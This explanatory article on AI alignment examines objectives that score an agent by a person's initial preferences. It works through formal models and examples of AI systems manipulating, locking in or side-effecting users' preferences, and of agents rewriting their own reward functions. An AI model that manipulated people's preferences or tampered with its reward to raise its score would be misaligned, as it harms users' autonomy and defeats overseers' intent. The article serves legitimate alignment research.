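# AI objectives fixed to a person's initial preferences

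## What does it mean to score an agent by a person's initial preferences?

An initial-preference objective is a rule for scoring everything an AI agent does by the preferences a person had when the agent started, however much the person later changes. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people want. It responds to the problem that people change their minds, sometimes because of an AI system, while most alignment methods assume they don't.

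Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the problem with the example of Alice. She has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant with an initial-preference objective would refuse, because that is what Alice initially wanted it to do.

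The rest of Carroll and colleagues' story shows why someone might score an assistant by Alice's initial preferences. If training had instead rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it might find that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables. It would then soothe her and support a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice really would be satisfied at the end, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying. Scoring the assistant by her first-day preferences removes this incentive, because making her easier to please no longer raises its score. It may not remove every incentive to change her.

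### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some *state* $s$, which for Alice's assistant might include the time of day, the contents of the fridge and her blood pressure. The agent picks an *action* $a$, such as placing an order or refusing one, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$. A *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to the step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps over which reward is added up. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon.

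An ordinary MDP has one reward function. If that function stands for how a person evaluates what happens, then using an MDP amounts to assuming that the person's evaluations never change. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption. Their dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds a preference state $\theta$, which is whatever in the person fixes how they now evaluate outcomes, and it has a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each value of $\theta$. The transition function becomes

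$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so the agent's action can move the person as well as the world. And the person's preferences can affect what the world does next, which will matter a good deal later: an Alice who craves burgers may go out and buy one herself.

The arrow from an AI system's action to a person's mind represents a real effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that change, but an AI can also cause changes they would not welcome, and the model represents both with the same arrow.

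### What the preference state contains

Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ a "cognitive state", which includes values, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person would rate a given step. The term is this broad because their working definition of a reward function is whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if someone ran it on the person now. Reward learning means estimating a reward function from what people say, choose or demonstrate, and current methods mostly assume that people choose roughly rationally and with full information. Errors and passing moods therefore end up in the estimate. For example, a weak chess player appears to be trying to lose, and someone who eats a donut after swearing off donuts appears to prefer them.

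*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people hold several layers of preference, from immediate wants through practical goals and commitments of identity to abstract values, and that these layers can conflict. Hunger and arousal also change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. If Alice sets up her assistant the evening after a frightening medical appointment, her initial state $\theta_0$ includes both her fright and her considered wish to be healthy, and a fixed target preserves both.

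Carroll and colleagues largely agree that a passing mood shouldn't count as a change of preference. Someone who doesn't want breakfast straight after eating it hasn't acquired new tastes, and they think it would be reasonable to model hunger, satiety and belief separately from preferences. But they doubt that anyone can separate them in practice. Doing so would require either a method that recovers a person's "true" reward function from biased behaviour, which they argue is impossible in general, or conditions so ideal that the person's feedback contains no bias, which nobody knows how to arrange. The DR-MDP therefore uses learned reward functions without removing the effects of mood. This seems like the right choice for studying real systems, but it makes the term "initial preferences" slightly misleading, because the objective also reflects the person's temporary state.

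### The objective

Write $\xi$ for a trajectory, the full record of states, preference states and actions from start to finish. The initial-preference objective is

$$U_{\mathrm{IR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the agent looks for the policy that makes its expected value as large as possible. A developer could end up with something close to this by learning a reward function from someone's feedback once and then training an agent on it unchanged.

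The subscript is the only distinctive part of the formula. The person's preferences may change to $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and so on, but the formula uses $\theta_0$ to score every step. Later preferences can still affect the total, but only by affecting which states of the world come about.

Two other objectives differ from this one only in their *anchor time*, the moment whose preferences they use:

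- The real-time objective replaces $\theta_0$ with $\theta_t$, so that each step gets its score from the person as they are at that step.
- The final-preference objective replaces $\theta_0$ with $\theta_H$, so that the person at the end rates the whole run in retrospect.

The same choice comes up outside this formalism. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) is about moral judgements that shift between sessions and asks whether an AI should follow the earlier preferences, the latest ones or some combination.

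A modeller could fold $\theta$ into the state of an ordinary MDP and write one reward function for the enlarged state, but would still have to decide which preferences to score by. If Alice's preferences change during a step, the reward for that step could depend on her preferences before or after the change. The obvious reading of the enlarged model uses her preferences at the start of the step, which is the same as the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can express it, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state, but the proof doesn't establish which objective to choose. Keeping $\theta$ separate lets the model represent a person's present opinion of a future in which they would feel differently, such as the opinion that it would be bad to be happily manipulated.

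Sometimes the choice makes no difference, because one policy is best under every preference state the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no such policy exists. Alice's case is normatively ambiguous if her first-day preferences favor a refusal, her later preferences favor a burger, and the assistant can't satisfy both.

### The inaction baseline

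To say that an agent changed someone, we must specify what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of permanent inaction, $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The person's preferences can still change under this policy, as Alice might drift back to burgers on her own. The *inaction baseline* is the resulting probability distribution over sequences of preference states, $(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

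These definitions cover more than what people usually mean by influence. They include changes the agent didn't intend, and cases where the person stays the same but would have changed if left alone.

Even once the baseline is defined, it can be hard to identify. A recommender system has to show something, and it isn't clear which selection amounts to doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inaction option because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The problem doesn't arise in the theory's small models, because the modeller stipulates what inaction is. For a deployed assistant, any doubt about the baseline carries over to claims about influence.

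### Bob and the conspiracy content

The simplest example in the paper has only one external state, so only the person can change. At each step, an AI system either exposes a man named Bob to conspiracy content or does nothing. Exposure puts Bob into an influenced state in which he is a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

In his natural state, Bob gives +10 to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to a step in which it exposes him to the content. In his influenced state, he gives −100 to a step in which it does nothing and +100 to exposure. Each pair of scores applies to every step, including those when he is in the other state. So natural Bob doesn't want the content even in a future where he has become a believer, and influenced Bob wants to keep receiving it even if he stops believing.

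Bob starts out in his natural state, and the horizon is three steps. Under inaction he stays natural throughout, so that is the baseline, and any exposure before the last step counts as influence on the sequence above. The totals for the two constant policies are:

| Policy | Objective | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Initial-preference | +10 | +10 | +10 | **30** |
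| Do nothing | Real-time | +10 | +10 | +10 | **30** |
| Always expose | Initial-preference | −100 | −100 | −100 | **−300** |
| Always expose | Real-time | −100 | +100 | +100 | **100** |

The first exposure lowers the score by 100 points under both objectives, because Bob is still in his natural state when that step begins. After that, the real-time objective uses the preferences Bob has once the exposure has changed him, and he is delighted, while the initial-preference objective keeps using the preferences he had at the start.

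Over $H$ steps, constant exposure scores $100H - 200$ under the real-time objective, and doing nothing scores $10H$. Exposure loses at one step (−100 against 10) and at two (0 against 20), but wins at every horizon of three or more. The main text of the paper also puts the turning point at the third step. A table in its appendix lists the same influence as optimal at every horizon, but the arithmetic supports the main text. Under the initial-preference objective, the totals are $-100H$ and $10H$, so exposure falls further behind as the horizon grows. The final-preference objective does worst of the three by natural Bob's standards. Over three steps, it gives 300 to constant exposure and 30 to inaction. Even over one step, exposure wins by 100 to 10, because a single exposure changes Bob into someone who approves of it.

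The scores in Bob's example are made up, and a defender of the real-time objective could dispute them. They could argue that if natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 is too small and should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and so on without end. The real-time total adds a −100 from one Bob to two +100s from another, which is meaningful only if both Bobs use the same scale. The initial-preference total doesn't require that assumption, because all its numbers come from one Bob, but it still assumes that his scores at different steps add up to something worth maximising.

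A second worry is about the story more than the numbers. Bob is an easy case for the initial-preference objective, because most readers will trust the natural Bob over the influenced one. Carroll and colleagues give a twin example with the same payoffs and the same transitions, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to get off the couch and work out. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100. Energised Diana gives it +100. The initial-preference objective leaves her on the couch, for exactly the reason that it leaves Bob alone, and here many people would hesitate. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two cases. (Nor does anything in it guarantee a good starting point: had Bob begun as a conspiracy theorist, the same formula would recommend exposing him forever.)

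Bob's example is also unusually simple because it has only one external state. His preferences can't affect anything that the initial-preference objective measures, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. Real people act on their preferences, and helping people usually changes their preferences a little. This makes three effects possible, and Alice's assistant could produce any of them.

The assistant could also cause a *side-effect preference change*, meaning that it changes Alice's preferences by accident. Suppose its constant refusals make Alice resent all advice about food, but she keeps eating the same meals. The first-day scores are the same with or without the resentment, so the assistant has no reason to cause or avoid it.

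The assistant could also change Alice's preferences to raise its own score. Alice does some of her own shopping, and she will buy fewer burgers if she finds them disgusting than if she has to resist them. An assistant scored by her first-day wish for healthy meals would therefore do better by cultivating the disgust, which makes this an *instrumental preference change*.

The assistant could also prevent a change that would otherwise have happened. Left to herself, Alice might have come to accept an occasional burger. If worry keeps her eating salads, the assistant scores higher by keeping her worried. Its influence then keeps her as she was on the first day, which is called *lock-in*.

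## Does a fixed target remove the agent's reason to change the person?

A fixed target removes one reason to change the person, because the agent can't raise its score by making them easier to please. Whether the agent has other reasons depends on how the person's preferences affect the rest of the world. Researchers first developed this idea for agents that might change their own goals, and the argument about people has the same strength and relies on the same assumptions.

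### Agents that judge the future by their present goals

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The danger is that it could rewrite the reward function to always return the maximum. To prevent this, Schmidhuber proposed that the agent simulate the futures open to it and judge them all by its current reward function. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied similar agents. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved that, under some common assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function (its rule for scoring histories) will not choose to.

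Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on the details. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. One string it can submit replaces its utility function with a rule that always returns 1. They compare three agents:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later ones, so no policy can earn more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Submitting the string earns exactly that, so it is an optimal move.
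- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees that its altered self would stop trying to win. It doesn't submit the string.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee any change in its own play. It expects the same score with or without the string, so it might submit it by accident.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls Schmidhuber's principle *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. In the notation used here, an agent choosing at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R_{\theta_k}(s_t)$ instead of $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t)$. If $k$ stays at 0 and $\theta$ describes a person rather than a program's settings, this change turns the real-time objective into the initial-preference objective. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal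 Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as judging futures by the "current or initial reward function". The two differ when the reward function changes, because a current-RF agent then adopts the new one, while an agent with an initial-preference objective keeps $\theta_0$. The designer of a current-RF agent must therefore also decide whether it should plan for such changes.

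Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply the same idea to people. A recommender system rewarded for clicks might do well by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The system can then raise its reward by finding posts the original user would have liked, but not by changing the user's opinions. However, if the model learns from clicks that people made after reading earlier posts, its predictions will include the effects of those posts, and the target will no longer be the user's original preferences. To avoid this, they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

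The realistic chess agent protects its utility function because its later moves will depend on it. An assistant with an initial-preference objective bases its later moves on a stored copy of Alice's first-day preferences, so it would lose points if someone corrupted the copy. That gives it no reason to prevent changes in Alice herself. The protection established by the self-modification theorems therefore applies to the copy rather than to Alice, and the assistant's attitude toward changes in her is closer to the ignorant agent's indifference.

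### The proof of indifference

The expected score of a policy $\pi$ is a sum over steps, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\mathrm{IR}}] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{s,a,s'} P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a,\, s_{t+1} = s')\; R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s').$$

The policy affects the right-hand side only through the probabilities of states and actions. The later preference states $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ don't appear there. So two policies that produce the same distribution over world states and actions get the same score, even if they change the person's preferences differently. This much holds in every DR-MDP, without any assumption about how people behave.

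The same reasoning covers actions that differ only in what they do to the person, provided that $R_{\theta_0}$ gives them equal scores. Suppose the system in Bob's example has a third action, a hint so faint that natural Bob rates it +10, the same as doing nothing, although it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Under the initial-preference objective, three steps of hints and three steps of inaction each score 30. Under the real-time objective, one hint followed by two exposures scores 10 + 100 + 100 = 210, against 30 for inaction. The fixed target removes the 180-point gain from converting Bob but adds no penalty for converting him.

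For the agent to disregard the person's mind altogether, something more has to hold. In a DR-MDP a policy can respond to the person's current preferences as well as to the state of the world. Assume that, given the present state and action, those preferences make no difference to what happens next in the world:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Now let $V_t(s,\theta)$ be the best expected score the agent can collect from step $t$ to the end, and work backwards.

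1. After the last step nothing remains to collect, so $V_H = 0$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$.
2. Suppose that $V_{t+1}$ depends only on the state. The best score from step $t$ is then
$$V_t(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s',\theta'} \mathcal{T}(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)\,\big[R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$
3. The bracket doesn't contain $\theta'$, so summing $\mathcal{T}$ over $\theta'$ leaves just the probability of $s'$. By the assumption, that probability doesn't depend on $\theta$ either:
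$$V_t(s,\theta) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$
4. The right-hand side depends only on $s$, so $V_t$ does too. Repeating the step takes the result back to the start.

The agent can therefore ignore what it knows about the person's later preferences and plan in an ordinary MDP with reward function $R_{\theta_0}$ without doing any worse on its objective.

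The proof also relies on $R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s')$ not taking the person's later preferences as an input. But people do have preferences about what they will come to want. If Alice's first-day wishes include not growing bitter about healthy food, and the modeller records her bitterness as part of the state $s$, the score can depend on it and the agent is no longer indifferent. The agent's indifference therefore depends partly on what the modeller chooses to include in $s$ and what in $\theta$.

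### Where the proof stops

The assumption about $\theta$ is reasonable for a reward function stored in a computer's memory. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call such a reward function *private*, meaning it can't directly affect the state of the world. They warn that this condition is easy to miss and may fail even for machines. An agent whose reward function others can inspect might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

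For people, the condition routinely fails because they act on what they want. Alice, for instance, can cancel her meal plan. Once her preferences help determine $s_{t+1}$, the last step of the proof fails because the probability of $s'$ still depends on $\theta$. $V_t$ can therefore differ between preference states, and the difference is how much the agent would gain from having Alice in one state rather than the other.

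Even if a person's moods and tastes have only a slight effect on events, that effect can accumulate, so the result may hold approximately only over a short horizon. Suppose Alice's first-day preferences give +1 to every day on which she eats from the meal plan and 0 to every day after she cancels it. While she craves burgers, there is a 1% chance each morning that she cancels for good. Without the craving she never cancels. Over 100 days the expected score is about 63 if the craving lasts and 100 if it is gone from the start. An assistant with an initial-preference objective would give up as many as about 37 points to remove the craving on the first day, even though the craving has only a 1% chance of changing what she does on any given morning.

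When the condition fails, a gain is possible but not guaranteed. The agent may have no way to affect the craving, or the craving may change only things that first-day Alice didn't care about, such as which shop she walks past.

### Drawing the argument as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one node can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides.

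A diagram of a two-step version of the assistant has a circle for each world state $S_0, S_1, S_2$ and each preference state $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2$, a square for each action $A_0, A_1$, and a diamond for each step's score, $U_0$ and $U_1$. Each action and state has an arrow to the next state. Actions, states and preferences have arrows to the next preference state, because the assistant and Alice's circumstances can both change her preferences. Each score has arrows from the states and action being scored, and from the preferences used to score them.

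The objectives differ in that last arrow. Under the real-time objective, the arrow into $U_1$ comes from $\theta_1$, which creates the path $A_0 \to \theta_1 \to U_1$. The assistant's first action changes Alice's preferences, and her changed preferences are used to score the second step. Under the initial-preference objective, the arrow into $U_1$ comes from $\theta_0$, which no action can affect. If preferences don't affect the world, $\theta_1$ leads only to $\theta_2$, where the path ends without reaching a score.

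If Alice acts on her preferences, the diagram needs another arrow, from $\theta_1$ to $S_2$, which opens the path $A_0 \to \theta_1 \to S_2 \to U_1$. The assistant changes Alice's preferences, which changes how she acts and therefore what happens, and the result is scored by her first-day preferences. Replacing the arrow $\theta_1 \to U_1$ with $\theta_0 \to U_1$ leaves this path open.

There may also be a dotted arrow from $\theta_1$ to $A_1$, because the assistant can often tell how Alice feels before it acts again. This creates a path from $\theta_1$ to the score through the assistant's next action. According to Everitt and colleagues, such a path gives an agent a reason to influence a variable only to make it more informative about something else. In the DR-MDP, the assistant already sees the whole state of the world, so it learns nothing it can use from Alice's preferences if they don't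 affect later states.

A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another, and the effect could be zero. The arrow also doesn't show the effect's size, so a designer can't tell from the diagram whether the path through Alice's cravings is worth 37 points or a hundredth of a point.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

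So far "a reason to change the person" has meant that the agent profits from the change. *Agent Incentives* makes this precise with the *instrumental control incentive*. Take a decision $D$ and some variable $X$, such as the user's opinions. Keep all the other effects of an optimal decision, but let $X$ take the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, and write $U_{X_d}$ for the resulting score. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

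$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on $X$ only if the diagram has a path from $D$ through $X$ to a score. For any diagram with such a path, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive. They explicitly exclude side effects. If $X$ leads to no score, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it, even if every optimal policy changes $X$ in the same way. Their definition covers a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

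Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition from the previous section, under which an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy shifts the person away from the inaction baseline, even as a side effect. Their extreme example is an objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random. The optimal policy is then as random as possible, regardless of how it affects people. If random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, the objective creates an incentive to influence them by this definition.

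Carroll and colleagues' definition and the instrumental definition can disagree in both directions, so the first is not just the second with side effects added. In Bob's original example, under the real-time objective with two steps instead of three, doing nothing is optimal and scores 20. The agent doesn't influence Bob, so it has no incentive on Carroll and colleagues' definition. But if Bob had become a conspiracy theorist after the first step, the same two inactions would score −90 in total, because the second would score −100. Bob's preferences therefore affect the score, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on them, even though it scores highest by leaving them as they are.

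| Case | Objective | Instrumental control incentive? | Incentive on Carroll and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, two steps | Real-time | Yes | No |
| Bob, three steps | Real-time | Yes | Yes |
| Bob, any number of steps | Initial-preference | No | No |
| Clickbait reader, two or more steps | Initial-preference | No | Yes |
| Alice's meal plan, if the assistant can cheaply end her craving | Initial-preference | Yes | Yes |

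In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a reader ordinary news, which counts as inaction, or clickbait. The reader enjoys clickbait more at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. As in Bob's case, only the person can change, so the disillusionment can't affect the initial-preference score. A recommender that maximizes this score still shows clickbait at every step, because the reader's initial preferences favor it, and the reader ends up disillusioned.

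This example is very close to the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, but the two papers reach opposite conclusions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that scoring by the user's original preferences removes the incentive to influence opinions. Carroll and colleagues reject the intuition that the initial-preference objective leaves no incentive to influence. In the clickbait example, they disagree only about the word "incentive". Both groups could accept that the system causes the reader's disillusionment but gains nothing from it, and Carroll and colleagues do say that the objective removes "direct" incentives.

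Alice's meal plan also involves a disagreement about causes. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* makes a single decision, and the user's changed opinions can't affect the score afterwards. The DR-MDP has many steps, and people can act on their changed preferences in ways that affect the score. The initial-preference objective therefore fails the narrower standard too.

Each definition suits a different purpose. If a diagram shows no instrumental control incentive, that conclusion holds however capable the agent becomes, and reaching it doesn't require estimating any reward values. A better optimiser won't search for ways to change the person, since it would gain nothing by finding them. This is a strong guarantee about what the agent pursues, but the agent may still change the person as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental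 influence is usually harmless. Using their definition requires a baseline and enough knowledge of the optimal policies to compare them with that baseline. It also covers changes that few people would mind, such as Alice coming to like lentils because her assistant keeps finding good recipes.

Neither definition matches what people usually mean by *trying* to change someone. An instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead defines intention by why an agent chose its policy. Under this definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental to its utility. The clickbait recommender therefore doesn't intend to disillusion its reader. An assistant that ended Alice's craving to keep her on the meal plan would intend the change, even though its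 target stayed fixed at her first-day preferences.

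## What happens to preferences the objective does not count?

An agent scored by a person's initial preferences has no incentive to consider the preferences they acquire later. Those later preferences are shaped as a side effect of whatever the agent does to raise its score. The clickbait recommender, for example, left its reader disillusioned.

### Ties and small gains

Suppose a student named Maya asks an AI tutor to get her the best grade it can in a statistics exam. The tutor can have her work through past papers for six weeks, or have her learn the same methods by analysing data on subjects she is curious about. Both plans give her an expected grade of 80, but the past papers would leave her hating statistics. Her initial preferences concerned only the grade, so the tutor's objective gives it no reason to prefer either plan. Its choice will depend on something irrelevant, such as which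 plan it considered first.

The timing matters because if Maya began to hate statistics before the exam, she might study less, which would give the tutor a reason to prevent the change.

A developer could instruct the tutor to break ties in favour of the plan that changes Maya less. That would settle this case, but exact ties are rare. If the past papers raise her expected grade to 80.01, there is no tie, and the tutor chooses them.

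The same holds for any gain, however small, and any amount of change. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ measure how far a policy $\pi$ moves the person's preferences from the inaction baseline, on whatever scale one likes. The agent prefers $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ whenever

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[U_{\mathrm{IR}}] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[U_{\mathrm{IR}}],$$

and $\Delta$ doesn't appear in this condition. To take the change into account, an objective would need an exchange rate between marks and units of $\Delta$, or a ceiling like the one Kanwal and Tran propose on how far a system may shift someone from a baseline. The initial-preference objective in effect sets the exchange rate to zero.

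The objective also gives no weight to welcome changes in preferences. Even if the data projects would give Maya a lifelong love of statistics and lower her score by only a hundredth of a mark, the tutor would still choose the past papers.

A tutor with only two plans may never face such a choice. But a more capable tutor compares more plans, and among thousands, many will probably score within a fraction of a mark of the best. The tutor then chooses between them by that fraction, whatever the effect on Maya's interest in the subject.

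### The man who wanted to be a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the person loses much more. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to act. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and will then give −10 to every step he spends living it.

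To work through the example, suppose that ambitious Derek gives +1 to each step he spends as a poet, and that a step not spent as a poet gets 0 from him both before and after his change of heart. (The −10 is Carroll and colleagues' number and the others are only for illustration.) The assistant's encouragement during the first step makes him a poet from the second step on, and he remains one for as long as it keeps encouraging him. Over ten steps the totals are:

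| Policy | Initial-preference objective | Real-time objective |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Keep encouraging | 9 | −90 |

The assistant with the initial-preference objective keeps encouraging him. It would score the same 9 points if he loved being a poet, so it gains nothing from his unhappiness. His change in preferences is a side effect of getting him what he first wanted.

If we replace −10 with $-M$, constant encouragement over $H$ steps scores $H-1$ under the initial-preference objective and $-M(H-1)$ under the real-time objective. $M$ occurs only in unhappy Derek's reward function, which the initial-preference objective never uses, so the assistant behaves the same whether $M$ is 10 or 10 million. Derek's loss, measured by his later preferences, therefore has no upper limit. His gain, measured by his earlier ones, can also be arbitrarily small, because the assistant would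 still encourage him if ambitious Derek gave each step as a poet +0.001 instead of +1.

The size of $M$ is meaningful only relative to unhappy Derek's scores for other things he dislikes, because multiplying all his scores by a thousand doesn't change which policies he prefers. If he gives −1 to a step with toothache, then $M = 1{,}000$ means that one step as a poet is as bad for him as a thousand steps with toothache, and the assistant would still encourage him.

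A better defence of the objective is that ambitious Derek knew what he was asking for, because he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless think it undesirable for an AI system to keep someone constantly unhappy only to satisfy a goal he no longer has. The arithmetic can't settle that disagreement. But the defence is much weaker for a Derek who wrongly assumed that poetry would make him happy, and the assistant would treat him the same way if he gave the life of a poet the same initial score.

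Unlike the real-time objective, the initial-preference objective protected Bob from conspiracy content. But the initial-preference objective leads Derek into a life he dislikes, while the real-time objective leaves him alone.

A table in the paper's appendix seems to contain a slip about this example. It lists encouragement as optimal under the initial-preference objective whichever preferences Derek starts with. But if he starts out disliking poetry, the objective scores every step by that dislike, so on the numbers above encouragement gets −90 and inaction gets 0. Another row of the table covers objectives that use one chosen reward function throughout, and it lists doing nothing as optimal for unhappy Derek's reward function. An initial-preference objective that starts from unhappy Derek uses that same function, so the two entries should agree. The entry for the clickbait reader seems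 to have the same problem, since a reader who starts out disillusioned prefers ordinary news. Neither slip affects the argument about Derek, in which he starts out ambitious.

### Are unintended changes milder than intended ones?

Derek's example proves that a side effect can be arbitrarily bad, but not that side effects usually are. Carroll and colleagues point out that much of the work on removing incentives rests on the assumption that accidental changes are generally less harmful than those an agent seeks. A reasonable argument for this assumption is that an agent that wants to change someone will search for whatever changes them most, while an indifferent agent will mostly happen on ordinary influences that pull in different directions.

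A toy calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an assistant chooses one of 1,000 messages at each step, and each message shifts the user's opinion up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.

- An assistant that wants to raise the opinion picks the message with the strongest upward push, which averages about 3.2. After 100 steps it has moved the user by about 320.
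- An assistant that picks messages for an unrelated quality, such as clarity, pushes up about as often as down. After 100 steps the user has typically moved by about 10, because most of the pushes cancel.

But the second result holds only if clarity is unrelated to the push. If the two have a correlation of 0.1, the clearest message pushes upward by about 0.32 on average, and after 100 steps the user has moved by about 32. That is a tenth of what the first assistant achieves, but the movement is steadily in one direction and grows in proportion to the number of steps. So the defence works best when whatever raises the agent's score is unrelated to whatever changes the person. For Derek the two are inseparable, because being a poet makes him dislike it.

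In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the assumption an explicit condition. They call part of the world *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily do harm there. Something can be both, like a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. But they say nobody knows how to prove stability in general. A single example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can refute it, while the evidence for it is empirical and a matter of degree.

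### Objectives that ignore effects through the person

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to train agents that don't use people's preferences as a means to a higher score. They divide the world into an ordinary part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$, which can be manipulated and is hard to write a reward for. Their main example of $Z$ is a user's preferences, since few designers would want to specify which preferences users should have. A *path-specific objective* gives an action credit only for effects that reach the score without passing through $Z$.

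To score a candidate action $a$, the designer first picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and works out how $Z$ would develop after it. The designer then calculates the total reward as though the agent had taken $a$ but $Z$ had developed as it would have after $\bar{a}$. Any benefit that $a$ would bring by changing $Z$ drops out of the calculation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the default course of $Z$:

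- Simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, which they consider the most principled option.
- Use a rule for how $Z$ tends to develop by itself.
- Hold $Z$ fixed, for instance at its initial value.

Research on path-specific objectives treats the frozen model of a user's original preferences in *Agent Incentives* as a case of holding $Z$ fixed. But a path-specific objective can go further than the initial-preference objective, which lets Alice's assistant gain up to about 37 points by ending her craving for burgers. If the path-specific calculation holds the craving at its default course, the assistant gains nothing by ending it.

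In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long route and collects 1. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a useful ability to adapt. When the delicate thing is a person's preferences, the same ability could let an agent make use of a change it had caused by accident.

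The method doesn't help Derek either. If we treat his preferences as delicate and hold them at their default course, he stays ambitious throughout the calculation. Encouragement still makes him a poet and ambitious Derek still approves, so the assistant encourages him. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. The method is also difficult to apply in practice, because experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

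### The simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommends articles and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and every user becomes more interested in whatever type of article they see. The networks learn from each round, and every ten steps copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't change users' interests to get clicks.

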